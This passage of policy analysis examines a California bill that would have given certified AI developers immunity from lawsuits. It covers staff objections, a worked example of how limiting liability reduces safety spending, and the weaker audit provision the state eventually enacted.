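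The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The shield would also have given companies a reason not to look too closely for dangers, since a company that didn't know of a danger could hardly have caused harm intentionally.

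An invented example shows how limiting liability can reduce safety spending. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. It prevents $3 million of harm on average, so a developer that has to compensate the victims should pay for it. A developer with full immunity saves nothing from it. If the law instead made it harder to sue, so that victims recovered half of their losses on average, the precaution would save the developer $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer would still do better to skip it.

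A certifying body could reply that it would refuse a certificate to any developer that skipped the precaution. The bill would have required certified developers to exercise "heightened care" and allowed the attorney general to withdraw a certifier's authority. A group of academics and civil-society experts supported it because AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up. Liability also has gaps, because it applies after the harm, victims may struggle to prove what caused it, and a large enough disaster could cost more than a developer can pay.

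These replies work only if the certifier is strict and thinks of the right precautions. The committee's staff doubted both, writing that no certification process could anticipate all the risks of complex AI systems and that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The evidence from Gujarat supports the second point, since the threat of losing their licences hadn't kept auditors there honest. The staff did call independent evaluation of developers "a strong policy aim", and suggested that the trust it earned might be reward enough without immunity.

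The bill's author first agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken proper care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The law that California eventually passed gives developers much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, had argued all along that courts could already take good safety practice into account.

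That answers most of the objection about immunity, but not the one about false confidence. A jury may give a clean audit more weight than it deserves, especially if nobody explains that the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Brundage and colleagues would give legal protection to a different group, the auditors and researchers who look for dangers in good faith. They would make it conditional on following good practice, and warn that it must not leave victims with nobody to hold responsible.
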